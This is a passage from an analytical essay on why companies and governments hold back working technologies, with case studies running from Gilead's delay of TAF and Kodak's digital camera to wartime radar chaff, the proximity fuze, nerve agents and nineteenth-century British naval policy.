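Gilead Sciences, an American drugmaker, has sold HIV drugs based on a compound called tenofovir since 2001. Tenofovir doesn't work when patients swallow it, so Gilead developed a modified form, TDF, that does. TDF helped save millions of lives, but it damaged the kidneys or bones of a small percentage of patients. Gilead also had a newer form, TAF, that worked at a lower dose and released less tenofovir into the blood. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval to sell it in November 2015. Its patent on TDF was due to expire in 2017.

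Patients who had taken TDF sued Gilead, saying it had known that TAF was safer and had held it back so that a new patented drug would be ready when cheap copies of the old one arrived. Documents the patients obtained were the basis of a 2023 New York Times investigation. An employee had drawn up a schedule that would have brought TAF to market in 2006, but the minutes of an internal meeting in 2003 recorded a worry that TAF would "ultimately cannibalize" sales of TDF. Gilead's head of research asked analysts to consider TAF as a way to extend the company's patent protection. In September 2003 they produced a plan to replace TDF with TAF, whose development would be "timed such that it is launched in 2015". In the best case, they expected the plan to bring in more than $1 billion a year in profit from 2018 to 2020.

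Gilead (2023) replied that companies routinely examine many scenarios and that it never carried out any of these. It said that in 2004 TDF had years of human data behind it, while TAF's long-term safety was unknown. It had put its effort into combining TDF with other medicines in a single daily pill, which made treatment much easier to follow. It returned to TAF in 2010 because people with HIV were by then living long enough to develop the bone and kidney problems of old age, which made a drug with a lower dose more attractive.

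Gilead's lawyers also presented a 2004 memo, which estimated that launching TAF in 2008 would add $1 billion to revenue over six years. They argued that a company interested only in profit would have hurried. But this estimate does not rule out a profitable delay. Discounted to 2004 at 10 percent a year, $1 billion a year from 2018 to 2020 is worth about $720 million, while an extra $1 billion spread evenly over 2008 to 2013 is worth about $545 million. This comparison is rough because the first figure is based on a best-case estimate of profit and the second on revenue, and because TAF might still have earned something in 2018 after an early launch.

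The California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead on August 3, 2026. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) wrote for five of the seven justices. The patients had conceded that TDF was not defective and that the data Gilead had on TAF in 2004 were not enough for approval. Those data included a 14-day trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. The majority held that a company can't really know that a new drug is safer before large trials. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and doctors might still prefer the old drug for some patients. A duty to hurry could also push companies to improve existing medicines at the expense of work on diseases with no treatment. *The Perils of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Epstein, 2025) had defended Gilead in a similar way, rejecting the claim that TAF's advantage was already clear.

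Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result, reasoning that a maker of a sound product has no duty to its customers to develop a better one. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that the court should have let a jury decide what Gilead knew and that juries routinely handle equally technical disputes, such as medical malpractice. Evans also warned that the majority's reasoning seemed to protect companies even if they delayed a drug after large trials had shown it to be safer. PrEP4All (2026), a patient advocacy group, said the decision left thousands of people with HIV without accountability.

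The court did not decide why Gilead stopped. Gilead's own lawyers described the replacement effect when they told the court that a drug no better than TDF would only have taken TDF's sales and brought "no added revenue". The two sides disagree about whether Gilead believed in 2004 that TAF was better. The 2003 plan is strong evidence against the company, since TAF reached the market in exactly the year its analysts had proposed. But in 2004 Gilead shelved a promising candidate that could still have failed, not a finished medicine.

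TAF has also turned out to be only modestly better than TDF for most people. It is easier on the kidneys and bones, but it can cause weight gain and raise cholesterol, and experts told the New York Times that the two drugs offer most patients roughly equal risks and benefits. The delay mainly hurt the minority of patients whom TDF harmed.

### Kodak's camera was not ready

Kodak is probably the best-known example of a firm that supposedly buried its own invention. In 1975 Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a digital camera. He later recalled that managers thought it was cute but told him not to talk about it. Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, after digital cameras had destroyed its film business, and popular accounts often link the bankruptcy to how the company handled Sasson's camera.

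Sasson's camera weighed about eight pounds. It took 23 seconds to store a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels on a cassette tape, and the user needed a television and a special playback unit to see it. Nobody could have sold it to ordinary photographers. Sasson told his managers that digital cameras might compete with film in 15 to 20 years, which proved about right.

Kodak kept working on digital cameras in the meantime. It built a sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and began selling a digital camera to professionals in 1991. By 2005 it was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Willy Shih, who had run its consumer digital business, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that its real problem was the loss of its technical advantage. Very few companies could make colour film, but almost any electronics firm could buy the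 parts for a digital camera, so profits would have been thin even if Kodak had started earlier.

The evidence of suppression is better for 1989, when Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a much more practical camera with a memory card. By Sasson's account, the marketing department did not want to sell it because it would hurt film sales. Even so, Kodak released its professional digital camera only two years later.

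### Why some delays lasted longer

The lengths of the delays suggest that captured innovation depends on a firm's ability to suppress its rivals, although Showalter and Edelson write that it doesn't. AT&T could keep other companies' machines off its lines, and it held back the answering machine for 15 years or more. Gilead had exclusive rights to tenofovir and could pause work on TAF for six years without fear that anyone else would launch it. IBM and GE had no comparable control over relational databases or fluorescent lamps, and in each case a smaller firm limited the delay to a few years. The theory of preemption would predict this pattern, but four cases are too few to prove it.

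The article also overstates how much AT&T withheld. It says that after AT&T opened a microwave link between New York and Boston in 1947, nobody built another commercial one for voice calls until MCI, a small competitor, did several decades later. But AT&T opened a coast-to-coast microwave network in 1951. The article also notes that Bell Labs developed the idea of the cellular network but that Japan had the first commercial one, in 1979. That delay came largely from regulation, since AT&T proposed a cellular system to the FCC in 1971 and then spent much of the following decade waiting for the agency to assign radio frequencies and license operators.

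These case studies also cover only firms that delayed, so they cannot show how often dominant firms delay. IBM, for example, already dominated the computer industry when it made its own machines obsolete with System/360. AT&T announced the transistor in 1948 and was licensing it widely by 1952, before any court required it to.

The antitrust argument is strongest for IBM's software. In the 1960s IBM included software in the price of its computers, so independent companies had to compete with something that looked free. IBM's lawyers concluded that they could not defend this practice in court. In late 1968, hoping to avoid a lawsuit, IBM announced that it would sell most software separately. The government sued anyway in January 1969, and IBM kept to the plan because going back would have weakened its defence. To sell programs separately, its engineers had to define clearly how each one connected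 to the others, which let other companies write compatible software. By 1980 the United States had more than 6,000 software companies, and sales of packaged software exceeded $2.7 billion.

Showalter and Edelson say they know of no independent software company in the United States in 1968, but their own article describes one, Applied Data Research, that won a software patent that year. IBM therefore enlarged a small industry that already existed. The connection to the relational database is also indirect, since Oracle's first product ran on computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, not IBM. Still, the government's case changed IBM's behaviour, even though the Justice Department dropped it in 1982, after 13 years.

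AT&T fought much harder against MCI, which applied in 1963 to build a microwave route between Chicago and St. Louis. The FCC took almost six years to approve it. AT&T then obstructed MCI's access to the local telephone lines it needed to reach customers. Over one weekend in April 1974, after an appeals court lifted an order protecting MCI, AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers. Within days, the FCC ordered AT&T to reconnect them. MCI had already sued AT&T, and the Justice Department sued in November. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the breakup took effect in 1984.

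By the time AT&T was broken up, the FCC and the courts had already opened its network to answering machines, modems and shared data lines, one at a time. The breakup took away AT&T's means of blocking the next device or service. Gilead faced no comparable pressure over TAF. Its exclusive rights were lawful, and its only fixed deadline was the expiry of its own patent. The 2026 ruling means patients in California cannot use negligence law to make a drugmaker bring a drug to market sooner.

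## Why did armies hold back weapons that worked?

Gilead could hold back TAF for six years because nobody else could sell it. An army can rarely count on having a new weapon to itself, because once it uses the weapon, the enemy can collect the pieces and build a copy. The army may do better to wait if it would lose more from the enemy having the weapon than it would gain from using it first.

Suppose a jamming device would save one side 30 bombers a month for the four months the enemy needs to counter it, or 120 bombers in total. But the enemy also copies the device, and the copy does damage equal to 50 bombers a month until the first side counters it. The first side should use the device if it can counter the copy in two months, when the damage would equal 100 bombers, but not if it needs four months, when the damage would equal 200.

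The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a weapon is easy to copy and hard to counter, and when its inventor has more to fear from it than the enemy does. The argument fails if the enemy already has the weapon, since using it then reveals nothing. But if the enemy has it and is also holding back, first use frees both sides to use it, and the case for waiting depends on which side would gain more.

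A side also has to choose when to use a surprise, because it rarely works twice. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models this choice for resources such as double agents. Its solution is to keep the surprise until the stakes pass a threshold. For example, suppose each month brings a 10 percent chance of a major battle, in which the surprise is worth 100, and otherwise a skirmish, in which it is worth 10. If the enemy has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the secret anyway, keeping it is worth about 66, so the side should save it for a major battle. Using it in a skirmish makes sense only if the risk of discovery exceeds about 47 percent a month. Codebreakers face the same choice whenever acting on a decoded message might reveal that they can read the code.

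### Window

A thin metal strip reflects radar strongly if it is half as long as the radar's waves. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, used waves of about 54 centimetres, so a bundle of 27-centimetre foil strips produced an echo like an aircraft's. Bombers that scattered enough foil could hide among the false echoes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023), one packet of chaff, as the Americans called the strips, could produce an echo the size of a B-17 bomber. The British worked out the method by early 1942 and called the strips Window, but anyone who picked one up could copy it.

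*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), traces the argument over using Window, strips of foil dropped from aircraft to confuse radar. In April 1942 the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, approved Window, thinking mainly of its effect on radar-aimed guns. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it could also blind the radar in night fighters. British night fighters depended on such radar and would be vulnerable if Germany copied Window, so the Chiefs withdrew their permission.

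By then the secret was leaking. Window was common gossip in the Royal Air Force (RAF) and had inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 air intelligence reported that it was "certain" the Germans understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought this completed the case for using Window at once.

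Sir Sholto Douglas, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, still feared what German foil would do to his fighters. When Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, called a meeting about Window on 4 November, Bomber Command's representative did not press for it, although Window would protect Bomber Command's own aircraft. Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, later wrote that he had been certain in 1942 that the time had come to take the risk. Webster and Frankland find his apparent indifference at the time hard to explain.

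By March 1943 the Air Staff believed that night fighters caused 70 percent of the bomber losses to enemy action and that guns caused the rest. It thought radar had guided half of those fighters and two-thirds of the guns, and estimated that Window would prevent 35 percent of these losses. By those shares, radar contributed to 55 percent of the losses, so the 35 percent figure appears to cover fighters alone. Even this lower estimate assumed that fighters without working radar would shoot down nothing.

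A conference on 2 April recommended using Window from 1 May, but found that the foil in production was the wrong size and that there was too little of it. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed Window again, until after the invasion of Sicily. At the last meeting, on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still worried about German raids on British cities. Portal replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". The Air Ministry now estimated that Germany could keep up attacks by only 10 to 15 long-range bombers a night. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and the meeting approved Window.

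Bomber Command first used Window, a radar-jamming foil, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It sent 791 aircraft and lost 12, or 1.5 percent, compared with 6.1 percent in its previous six heavy attacks on the city. Within two days, Air Ministry staff calculated that Window had saved 78 aircraft, but by their own percentages the saving was only 36 (4.6 percent of 791). Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the historian Alfred Price, who puts the saving at about 35 or more, which must be nearer the truth.

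Window let the bombers return to Hamburg repeatedly without their usual losses. By 3 August the raids had killed up to 41,000 people.

The Germans adapted within days. Their controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream and left pilots to find targets by eye. Bomber Command's losses in its four major raids on Hamburg rose from 1.5 percent to 2.2, 3.5 and 4.0 percent. German adaptation doesn't explain all of the increase, because losses usually rose with repeated attacks on one city and the last raid ran into violent thunderstorms.

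| Major operations, 1943 | Aircraft sent | Failed to return | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July (no Window) | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Four raids on Hamburg, 24 July to 2 August | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
| Other raids on Germany, to mid-November | 13,926 | 609 | 4.4% |

Portal estimated that Window could have saved 230 bombers between 1 April and mid-July 1943. The Chiefs of Staff put the number at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Most heavy bombers carried seven men, so that is up to 2,000 airmen killed or captured. Webster and Frankland call the delay in using Window a sorry story, and the German bomber force's part in causing it a successful bluff.

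Both wartime figures depend on Window continuing to save about a third of the bombers for three and a half months. The record after Hamburg suggests it would have saved far fewer. If losses over the Ruhr had run at 4.4 percent, as they did after the Hamburg raids, Bomber Command would have lost about 60 fewer aircraft there. This estimate is probably too low, because many of the later targets lay deeper inside Germany and losses were expected to rise without Window. But the higher figures don't account for the fact that Bomber Command could surprise the Germans only once. If it had used Window in April, it would have saved more aircraft over the Ruhr but fewer over Hamburg.

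The same point is the best defence of waiting. At the start of 1943 Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft with crews available on an average day, far fewer than it sent to Hamburg in July. A surprise that lasted a few weeks was worth more to the larger force. Webster and Frankland suggest that Harris may have preferred to wait for the spring of 1943 once he had missed the main season of 1942. That could justify a delay until April, but not the last three months, when the bombers were already fighting a major campaign and Window was still held back because of other people's worries.

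Germany had also discovered that foil could jam radar. It called the foil Düppel and, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, held it back for fear of handing the RAF a way to defeat German radar. This was sensible because Germany had few bombers left to protect and relied on radar to defend its cities, so it had much more to lose than Britain did if both sides used foil. Britain held back for the same reason, which was a mistake because it had less to lose.

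The German air ministry called for immediate work on countermeasures to foil in October 1942, according to a wartime timetable summarised in *Düppel considerations*. British intelligence reported the same month that Germany knew about foil. The timetable contradicts the strong version of a common story, in which the Germans were so afraid of a leak that they forbade even research into a defence. In January 1943 a test centre proposed using the Doppler effect, the change in a radio echo's frequency when the object reflecting it moves. Foil slows down almost as soon as it leaves an aircraft, so its echo differs from that of a moving bomber. But German engineers did not demonstrate a device using this effect until 10 August, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid.

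German bombers began dropping foil over England that October and used it again in the raids on London in early 1944. It worked to some extent, as the Germans picked up signs that British night fighters were chasing one another. Fighter Command had been right about what foil would do if the Germans copied it, but there were too few German bombers for it to matter much. The Germans did better at the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, where foil helped about 100 bombers surprise a crowded harbour.

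### The proximity fuze

In the early 1940s, gunners had to set a timer on most anti-aircraft shells before firing, and a small error made the shell useless. The American proximity fuze contained a tiny radio that sensed a nearby aircraft and set off the shell. The cruiser USS *Helena* used it to shoot down a Japanese aircraft in January 1943.

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, allowed the proximity fuze only where the enemy was unlikely to recover a shell that failed to explode. Ships could fire it because duds would sink. Guns on land could use it only where duds would fall in the sea or on friendly territory, which let gunners on the English coast use it against V-1 flying bombs in the summer of 1944. Within about four weeks, the share of targets they destroyed rose from roughly a quarter to more than three-quarters, although new radar and automatic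 aiming also helped.

The Allies had a better reason to hold back the fuze than Window. Window's foil helps bombers get past guns, and by 1943 the Allies had far more bombers than Germany. The fuze helps guns hit bombers, so a German copy would have threatened the thousands of Allied aircraft over Germany, while Germany had few bombers left for Allied guns to shoot at. Rationing also did little harm at sea and in the defence of England, where the Allies could still get much of the fuze's benefit.

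Withholding the proximity fuze hurt the Allies more on land. Artillery shells with the fuze burst above the ground and hit soldiers in trenches who would have been safe from ordinary shells. Allied armies fought through Italy and France without the new shells. The Combined Chiefs agreed to release the fuze for land warfare from late December 1944, then brought the date forward when Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December. General George Patton wrote that armies would need a new way of fighting once all of them had the shell.

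During that battle the Germans captured a dump containing about 20,000 of the fuzes. They seem to have learned nothing useful from them, and the war in Europe ended less than five months later. A fuze is also much harder to copy than a strip of foil, since its radio has to survive being fired from a gun. German engineers had worked on their own proximity fuzes since the 1930s without getting one into service. The British learned of this work in November 1939, when an anonymous informant sent them a component from a German design.

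The captured dump worried the Americans enough that they tested a radio jammer against their own fuze, and they found that it could make the shells explode too early. Even a successful German copy might therefore not have stayed useful for long. Releasing the fuze in December was a reasonable gamble because a copy that arrived after the war would do no harm, but the same gamble would have been more dangerous in 1943.

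In the same month that the Allies allowed the fuze to be used on land, Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer spying for the Soviet Union, gave his contact a complete one. The restrictions on its use had done nothing to prevent this, because they were designed to keep the Germans from recovering duds.

### German nerve agents

German chemists discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. Both are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. By the end of the Second World War, Germany held thousands of tons of tabun but had never used it in battle. Its enemies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany had them.

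One explanation for why Germany held back its nerve agents is that Hitler thought the Allies had them too. In May 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad, he discussed gas with Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben. Ambros later testified that he had warned Hitler that the Allies probably knew of the nerve agents, because related chemistry had been published, and could make more of them than Germany could. German experts had also noticed that American journals had stopped mentioning certain chemicals, but this was because of wartime secrecy about insecticides, not nerve agents.

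Ambros gave this account after the war, while facing charges over IG Farben's use of slave labour, and he had an obvious interest in appearing to have talked Hitler out of using gas. I would not rely much on the exact words. It is easier to believe that German officials expected the Allies to have nerve agents, since they knew how much of the science was public.

In May 1943 the British captured a German chemist in Tunisia who told his interrogators about a new and very powerful gas. British specialists received the report that summer but gave it little weight. The Allies did not realise what Germany had until April 1945, when they examined captured shells.

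Fear of retaliation is a stronger explanation because it doesn't require Hitler to have been mistaken. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in June 1943. The Allies had large stocks of older gases such as mustard, and by then they had the bombers to deliver them. They also kept some close to the front. An American freighter sunk at Bari was carrying mustard gas bombs. Germany could have expected terrible reprisals even if it had known that nobody else had tabun.

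Germany was also badly prepared for a gas war. It did not have enough good masks for its civilians, and its army still relied on horses to move supplies. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told interrogators after the war that the lack of an effective gas mask for horses had been a decisive obstacle. By 1944 his air force was too weak to deliver much gas over enemy territory. Earlier, when Germany was advancing quickly, contaminated ground would have slowed its own troops.

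These explanations fit different years. While Germany was winning, it had little use for gas. From 1943 the threat of retaliation was probably enough on its own to deter it, and the belief that the Allies had nerve agents made holding back easier by removing any hope of a one-sided advantage. That belief may have mattered most in June 1944, when Allied troops were crowded onto the Normandy beaches. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold.

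Fear of retaliation explains less about the last months of the war. By March 1945 much of urban Germany was in ruins, and Hitler was ordering the destruction of its remaining industry and transport, so he had little left to protect. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said that some Nazi leaders had urged the use of nerve agents and that he had opposed them. His memoirs present him favourably, so this evidence is weak. But a collapsing army would have struggled to organise such an attack, and many of its officers knew they would soon be Allied prisoners.

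Nerve agents therefore fit only part of the theory. Hitler feared that the Allies would retaliate if he used tabun, not that they would learn how to make it, since he believed they already knew. This kind of deterrence can last as long as both sides can retaliate, while secrecy about a device lasts only until somebody else thinks of it.

### Lord Dundonald's plan

A much older case lasted longer. In 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer and later the 10th Earl of Dundonald, proposed attacking French harbours and forts with smoke to blind the defenders and sulphur fumes to drive them out. A committee that included the Duke of York, two admirals and the rocket designer William Congreve took the idea seriously. The government rejected it, partly because enemies could use the method against Britain and its colonies, and asked Cochrane to keep it secret. He did, even while commanding the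 navies of Chile and Brazil.

He offered the plan again in the 1840s. In 1846 another committee accepted that smoke might be useful but rejected the fumes as contrary to civilised warfare. During the Crimean War he proposed it for the Russian fortresses of Kronstadt and Sevastopol. Ministers were still considering it when Sevastopol fell in September 1855. The plan became public in 1908, when an editor published it with the papers of Lord Panmure, who had been war minister when Sevastopol fell.

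Nobody had tested the plan in battle, so it does not count as a working weapon. The government's fear of copying made sense because Britain had the strongest fleet and harbours all over the world. It had less reason to be confident that the plan would stay secret. Greek armies had used burning sulphur in sieges more than two thousand years earlier, and any European chemist knew that the fumes were choking. Germany relied on its own chemical industry when it released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and a century of British secrecy had done nothing to prevent it.

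### Guessing what the enemy has

In 1942 British commanders delayed using Window, a radar-jamming foil, because they thought it would reveal the idea to Germany, which already had it. In 1943 Hitler seems to have ruled out nerve agents partly because he thought Germany had no lead, though it had a very large one. These opposite mistakes both led to restraint. Neither government could check its guess by watching the battlefield, because an enemy that is saving a weapon behaves just like one that doesn't have it. According to the Science Museum Group, neither side was sure that the other knew about foil.

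Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. An opponent who follows his threshold saves a surprise for a major battle and acts predictably in minor ones, and the longer this goes on, the more confident leaders become that they understand him. Axelrod also argues that better observation can create more opportunities for deception, because people trust what they see.

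Lack of intelligence was only part of the problem, since Britain had good intelligence on Window from October 1942 and still waited another nine months to use it. Fighter Command and the civil defence ministry would be held responsible for any German raid that got through. The bombers lost for lack of Window were among the losses Bomber Command already expected, and its own representative had not asked for the device in November 1942.

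## Can a dominant power hold a technology back for decades?

Britain held back Window for 15 months. Popular histories describe two much longer delays, though both accounts are partly wrong. They claim that Tokugawa Japan gave up guns for more than two centuries, and that Britain's Royal Navy resisted submarines, steam and armour for much of the nineteenth century. The two cases are still worth comparing because Japan had no rival close enough to exploit a delay, while Britain had France.

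### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese matchlocks in the 1540s. By 1600 one lord could bring 1,200 gunners to a battle, along with 850 spearmen and 200 archers. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil wars, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603, and defeated his last serious enemies in 1615.

In 1607 his government made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Smiths there had to report sales to Edo, the capital. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not take unauthorised work. Smiths at Sakai, near Osaka, kept making guns, but they also needed approval to sell them. Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and almost 3,900 in 1653. Estimates of its yearly output around 1700 range from under 50 to about 500.

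Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made this decline famous in a 1979 book. As Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised the book, the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and resumed using them only when American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin offered this as proof that a society can reverse progress in weapons.

Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, and by 1836 they had 586. Even after thousands of peasants fought their lords in the Shimabara uprising of 1637 and 1638, a new lord returned confiscated guns to the villagers within about a year.

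Villagers needed guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) describes these guns as farm tools that people did not use against one another until disorder spread in the 1840s. The government licensed guns for hunting and for scaring animals, and confiscated many of the rest. Most village guns nominally belonged to the local lord, who lent them out for a season or a year.

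Peace did more than these rules to keep guns out of fights. Villages no longer had to defend themselves against raiders, and they faced terrible punishment if they used weapons in quarrels over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns usually fired them only as signals.

The Tokugawa shogunate kept its own guns and restricted other people's, which protected its lead, so this wasn't the 250-year firearms ban that Maas's list describes. But Japan did give up improving its guns. Its rulers knew from 1643 of the flintlock, which was more convenient than the matchlock, and a Dutch captain gave the shogun one in 1721, but flintlocks never spread there.

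Better guns would have mattered to the shogunate only if someone else might get them first, and it had made that unlikely. It required regional lords to spend much of their time in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, which kept them short of money for war. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki. After its failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s, Japan fought no major foreign war for more than two centuries.

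That security depended on foreign powers staying away. Japanese scholars were warning about Western weapons by 1825, and one reported in 1842 that Edo's coastal defences were poor. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in 1853, the shogunate had neither modern guns nor the money to buy many. It had to let the lords rearm themselves, and in 1868 some of them overthrew it. The long peace was valuable to Japan, but falling behind in weapons helped bring down the government that had kept it.

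### Fulton's submarine

Britain never had that kind of isolation. In 1803 it sent an agent to Paris to recruit Robert Fulton, an American engineer who had built a submarine and offered it to France. Fulton was surprised, and told the agent that Britain had no interest in introducing such a vessel. He later warned the British government that the submarine's purpose was to let weaker navies attack stronger ones.

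According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), a commission of scientists and engineers rejected Fulton's submarine in June 1804 but recommended experiments with his torpedoes, which were floating explosive charges with clockwork timers. In July the prime minister, William Pitt, signed a contract that gave Fulton £200 a month. If arbitrators found that his system worked but the government decided not to use it, he would receive £40,000 for handing it over. Fulton promised to keep the plans secret for 14 years.

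Pitt wanted to use the torpedoes because Napoleon was assembling an invasion fleet at Boulogne. In October 1804 the navy attacked the fleet with fireships and huge floating charges, but destroyed only one small boat, which ran into a charge by accident. Sir Evan Nepean, a former Secretary to the Admiralty, worried that the French would retaliate with similar weapons and that Britain could then no longer count on its naval strength. A year later Fulton blew apart the anchored brig *Dorothea* in a demonstration, but attacks on French ships kept failing.

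Nelson's victory at Trafalgar in October 1805 removed Britain's urgent need for Fulton's weapons, and Pitt died the following January. His successor, Lord Grenville, did not want a weapon that others could turn against Britain. In August 1806 arbitrators accepted that submarines were feasible and that torpedoes could sink ships. But they decided that Fulton had achieved too little to earn £40,000, and that keeping his system from France was not worth that much either. He left with about £15,000 in total, free to publish everything, and returned to the United States to continue his experiments.

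Britain thus declined either to use the technology or to pay for secrecy. This turned out well for several decades, mainly because nobody could yet build a submarine that worked reliably in war. Fulton had told Pitt in 1804 that perfecting one would probably take any nation years. The Admiralty's refusal did little to delay the submarine's development further, since Fulton had moved to another country with his plans.

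### What the Admiralty did and didn't say

The best-known comment on Fulton comes from Admiral Lord St Vincent, who supposedly called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of war that the dominant naval power did not want. The quote comes from Fulton's own later account of his conversation with St Vincent. It is plausible, since others had the same worry, but when he wrote it Fulton was trying to persuade Americans that his weapons frightened Britain.

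A warning about steam attributed to the British Admiralty is much less well supported. War History Online's *Why the World’s Greatest Naval Power Opposed the Use of Steam Ships* says the Admiralty warned in 1828 that steam would strike "a fatal blow at the naval supremacy of the Empire". Other versions attribute the warning to Lord Melville, then head of the Admiralty. Brown, in *Correspondence* (1980), quotes a historian at the Public Record Office who found that nobody said it, and that Melville's actual minute on the supposed occasion took the opposite view. Hore (2000), in *Lord Melville, the Admiralty and the Coming of Steam Navigation*, also argues that Melville's Admiralty embraced new technology. The navy launched its own screw-driven steamer in 1843, five years after the first seagoing one, and began fitting engines to existing battleships in 1846.

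### Waiting, then outbuilding

The Admiralty had a policy of letting others go first. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, set it out in 1858. He argued that a country with such a large navy should not introduce a change that would require a new and costly class of ship until foreign powers forced it to. Once they did, Britain had to follow. This is Arrow's replacement effect applied to a fleet, since Britain owned the most ships that a new type would make obsolete.

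France tested the policy almost immediately. Its designer Dupuy de Lôme finished plans for *Gloire*, a wooden steam frigate covered in iron plates, in November 1857, according to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*. The French navy ordered the ship in March 1858. Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* (1998) notes that Britain had its own design for a wooden-hulled ironclad that same month but deliberately left the first move to France. Britain had the industry to build its design, but no seagoing ironclad to shelve.

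In May 1859 Britain ordered *Warrior*, which had an iron hull as well as armour and was faster than *Gloire*. *Gloire* entered service in August 1860 and *Warrior* in October 1861, so France had the only seagoing ironclad for 14 months. The following totals for the larger ironclads are counted from the dates in Lambert's lists.

| End of year | French ironclads in service | British ironclads in service |
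|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1861 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1863 | 6 | 5 |
| 1864 | 6 | 9 |
| 1865 | 11 | 10 |
| 1866 | 12 | 16 |
| 1868 | 16 | 24 |

The British figures include two ships built for coastal defence, so France's lead in 1865 was slightly larger than it looks. The table also leaves out both sides' smaller ironclads, and France had more of these by the end of the decade. Even so, Britain had caught up by the mid-1860s and then pulled ahead.

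Britain could wait partly because it could see what France was doing. Its military attaché in Paris, Colonel Claremont, visited the yard at Toulon while *Gloire* was being built and watched French guns firing at armour plate. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes how Walker played down these reports, arguing that iron-sided ships would be unstable and that better guns would defeat their armour. But the Admiralty had the information when it needed to act. The French hardly tried to hide the ships, because Napoleon III wanted them to put pressure on Britain.

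Ships also took years to build: *Gloire* and *Warrior* each took about 29 months from order to service. If Britain had learned of *Gloire* only when it was finished, a rival ship ordered that month would have been ready around January 1863, when France already had six ironclads. Because Britain found out during construction, it could respond before the French had a fleet.

British yards could build more ships than French yards, though they built each one no faster. In 1860 France ordered ten ironclads and nine floating batteries, which was as much as its resources could handle, and the ironclads took four to seven years to complete. Britain could use private shipyards that already worked in iron, and it converted seven unfinished or existing wooden battleships. It could raise the money too, and its naval spending rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861. The switch from wood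 to iron also helped Britain, because in 1858 it had only about half as much ship timber in store as France.

The policy was riskier than it looks from the final totals. In February 1861 the Admiralty's naval members warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. At the end of May 1862 France had five of these ironclads in service and Britain had two. One of them was *Defence*, a cheaper ship, slower and less well protected than *Gloire*. Britain had also ordered three more wooden battleships in 1859, just before they became obsolete.

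Lambert argues that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, never considered the French ships a serious threat and used the public alarm to get funding for forts around the dockyards. In Lambert's account, Napoleon wanted British support for his plans in Europe, not a war. Britain also still had a powerful wooden fleet. But a rival that wanted to exploit its temporary advantage might have been much more dangerous. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's view that other nations' reluctance to fight mattered as much to British foreign policy as naval supremacy did.

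### Why Fisher went first

Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, dropped Walker's policy. Most battleships then carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Gunners were learning to hit targets at much longer ranges, where the lighter guns were of little use. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and could make 21 knots, about three more than its predecessors.

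Fisher had reason to think that someone else would soon build such a ship. An Italian designer had published the idea in 1903. The US Congress authorised two in March 1905, and in May Japan began one designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns, though a shortage meant it received fewer. Britain laid down *Dreadnought* that October to preempt other navies, and Fisher had the ship finished in about 14 months, partly by taking gun turrets intended for two other battleships.

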